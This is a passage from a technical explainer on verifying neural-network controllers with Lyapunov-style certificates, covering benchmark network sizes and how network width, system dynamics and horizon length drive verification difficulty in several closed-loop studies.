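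A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable, meaning that it settles at a target state. The function assigns each state a number that is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. For the steering controller, the distance from the centre line, V(p) = |p|, works. The verifier checks whether any position between −1 and 1, outside a tiny interval around 0, leads to a next position with an equal or higher V. An UNSAT answer proves that the car approaches the centre line until it enters that interval.

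V can itself be a neural network, and here it is ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p). The query contains one copy of the controller and two of V, for the positions before and after the step. That makes six ReLU units in total, however many steps the drive lasts. An ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN can answer the query if it can also represent one step of the car's motion.

The hard part is then finding the certificate. Amir and colleagues note that finding a useful invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave, is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always succeed. Designers often train a second network as the certificate and then verify it. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, but the designer has to retrain the certificate, the controller or both.

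The check also has to hold throughout a large region of states, not just near one set of readings, and many units are likely to be unstable over that region. This may explain why the certificate benchmarks in the 2025 VNN-COMP competition use such small networks. The networks in LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on stable control, have only 275 parameters. Those in cersyve, the safety-certificate benchmark on which only α,β-CROWN answered all 12 queries, have about 1,000 to 4,000. Even the original DDPG actor was about 30 times as large as the largest of these.

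### Network, dynamics or horizon

In the racing study, the network took between 5 and 20 per cent of Verisig's total running time. Most of the rest went into the car's motion and the laser scanner, so a verifier that handled the network instantly would have saved at most a fifth of the time.

But this split understates the network's influence. When the TD3 networks went from 64 to 128 units per layer, the time spent on the network rose about fivefold and the time spent on everything else more than doubled, even though the car and hallway were the same and the average number of paths hardly changed. A wider network probably produces sets of steering angles that take longer to carry through the car's equations. The cruise-control results show a similar pattern. With the same cars and 50 steps, going from 60 to 200 units made the analysis take 12 times as long and the results less conclusive.

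When a tool unrolls the network, the number of steps alone can make verification too hard. Aurora's 48 units are easy to verify for a single decision, and its environment adds almost nothing to the query, yet Marabou could not handle nine steps. Reachability analysis is less sensitive to the number of steps if it keeps the connection between state and action, as the braking study shows. The difficulty then depends more on the system's motion, which was linear for the brake and far harder to analyze for the racing car.

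For controllers with up to a few hundred units, the dynamics and the horizon therefore account for most of the difficulty. With an actor of 1,800 units, the network itself would also be substantially harder to verify. The largest controller in these closed-loop studies had 500 units, and the studies date from 2019 to 2021, before many of the advances in bound propagation. Faster bounds would help with the network's part of each step, but the designer would still need a model of how a TORCS car slides and a way to keep the approximation error from growing as wide as the track over 500 steps.
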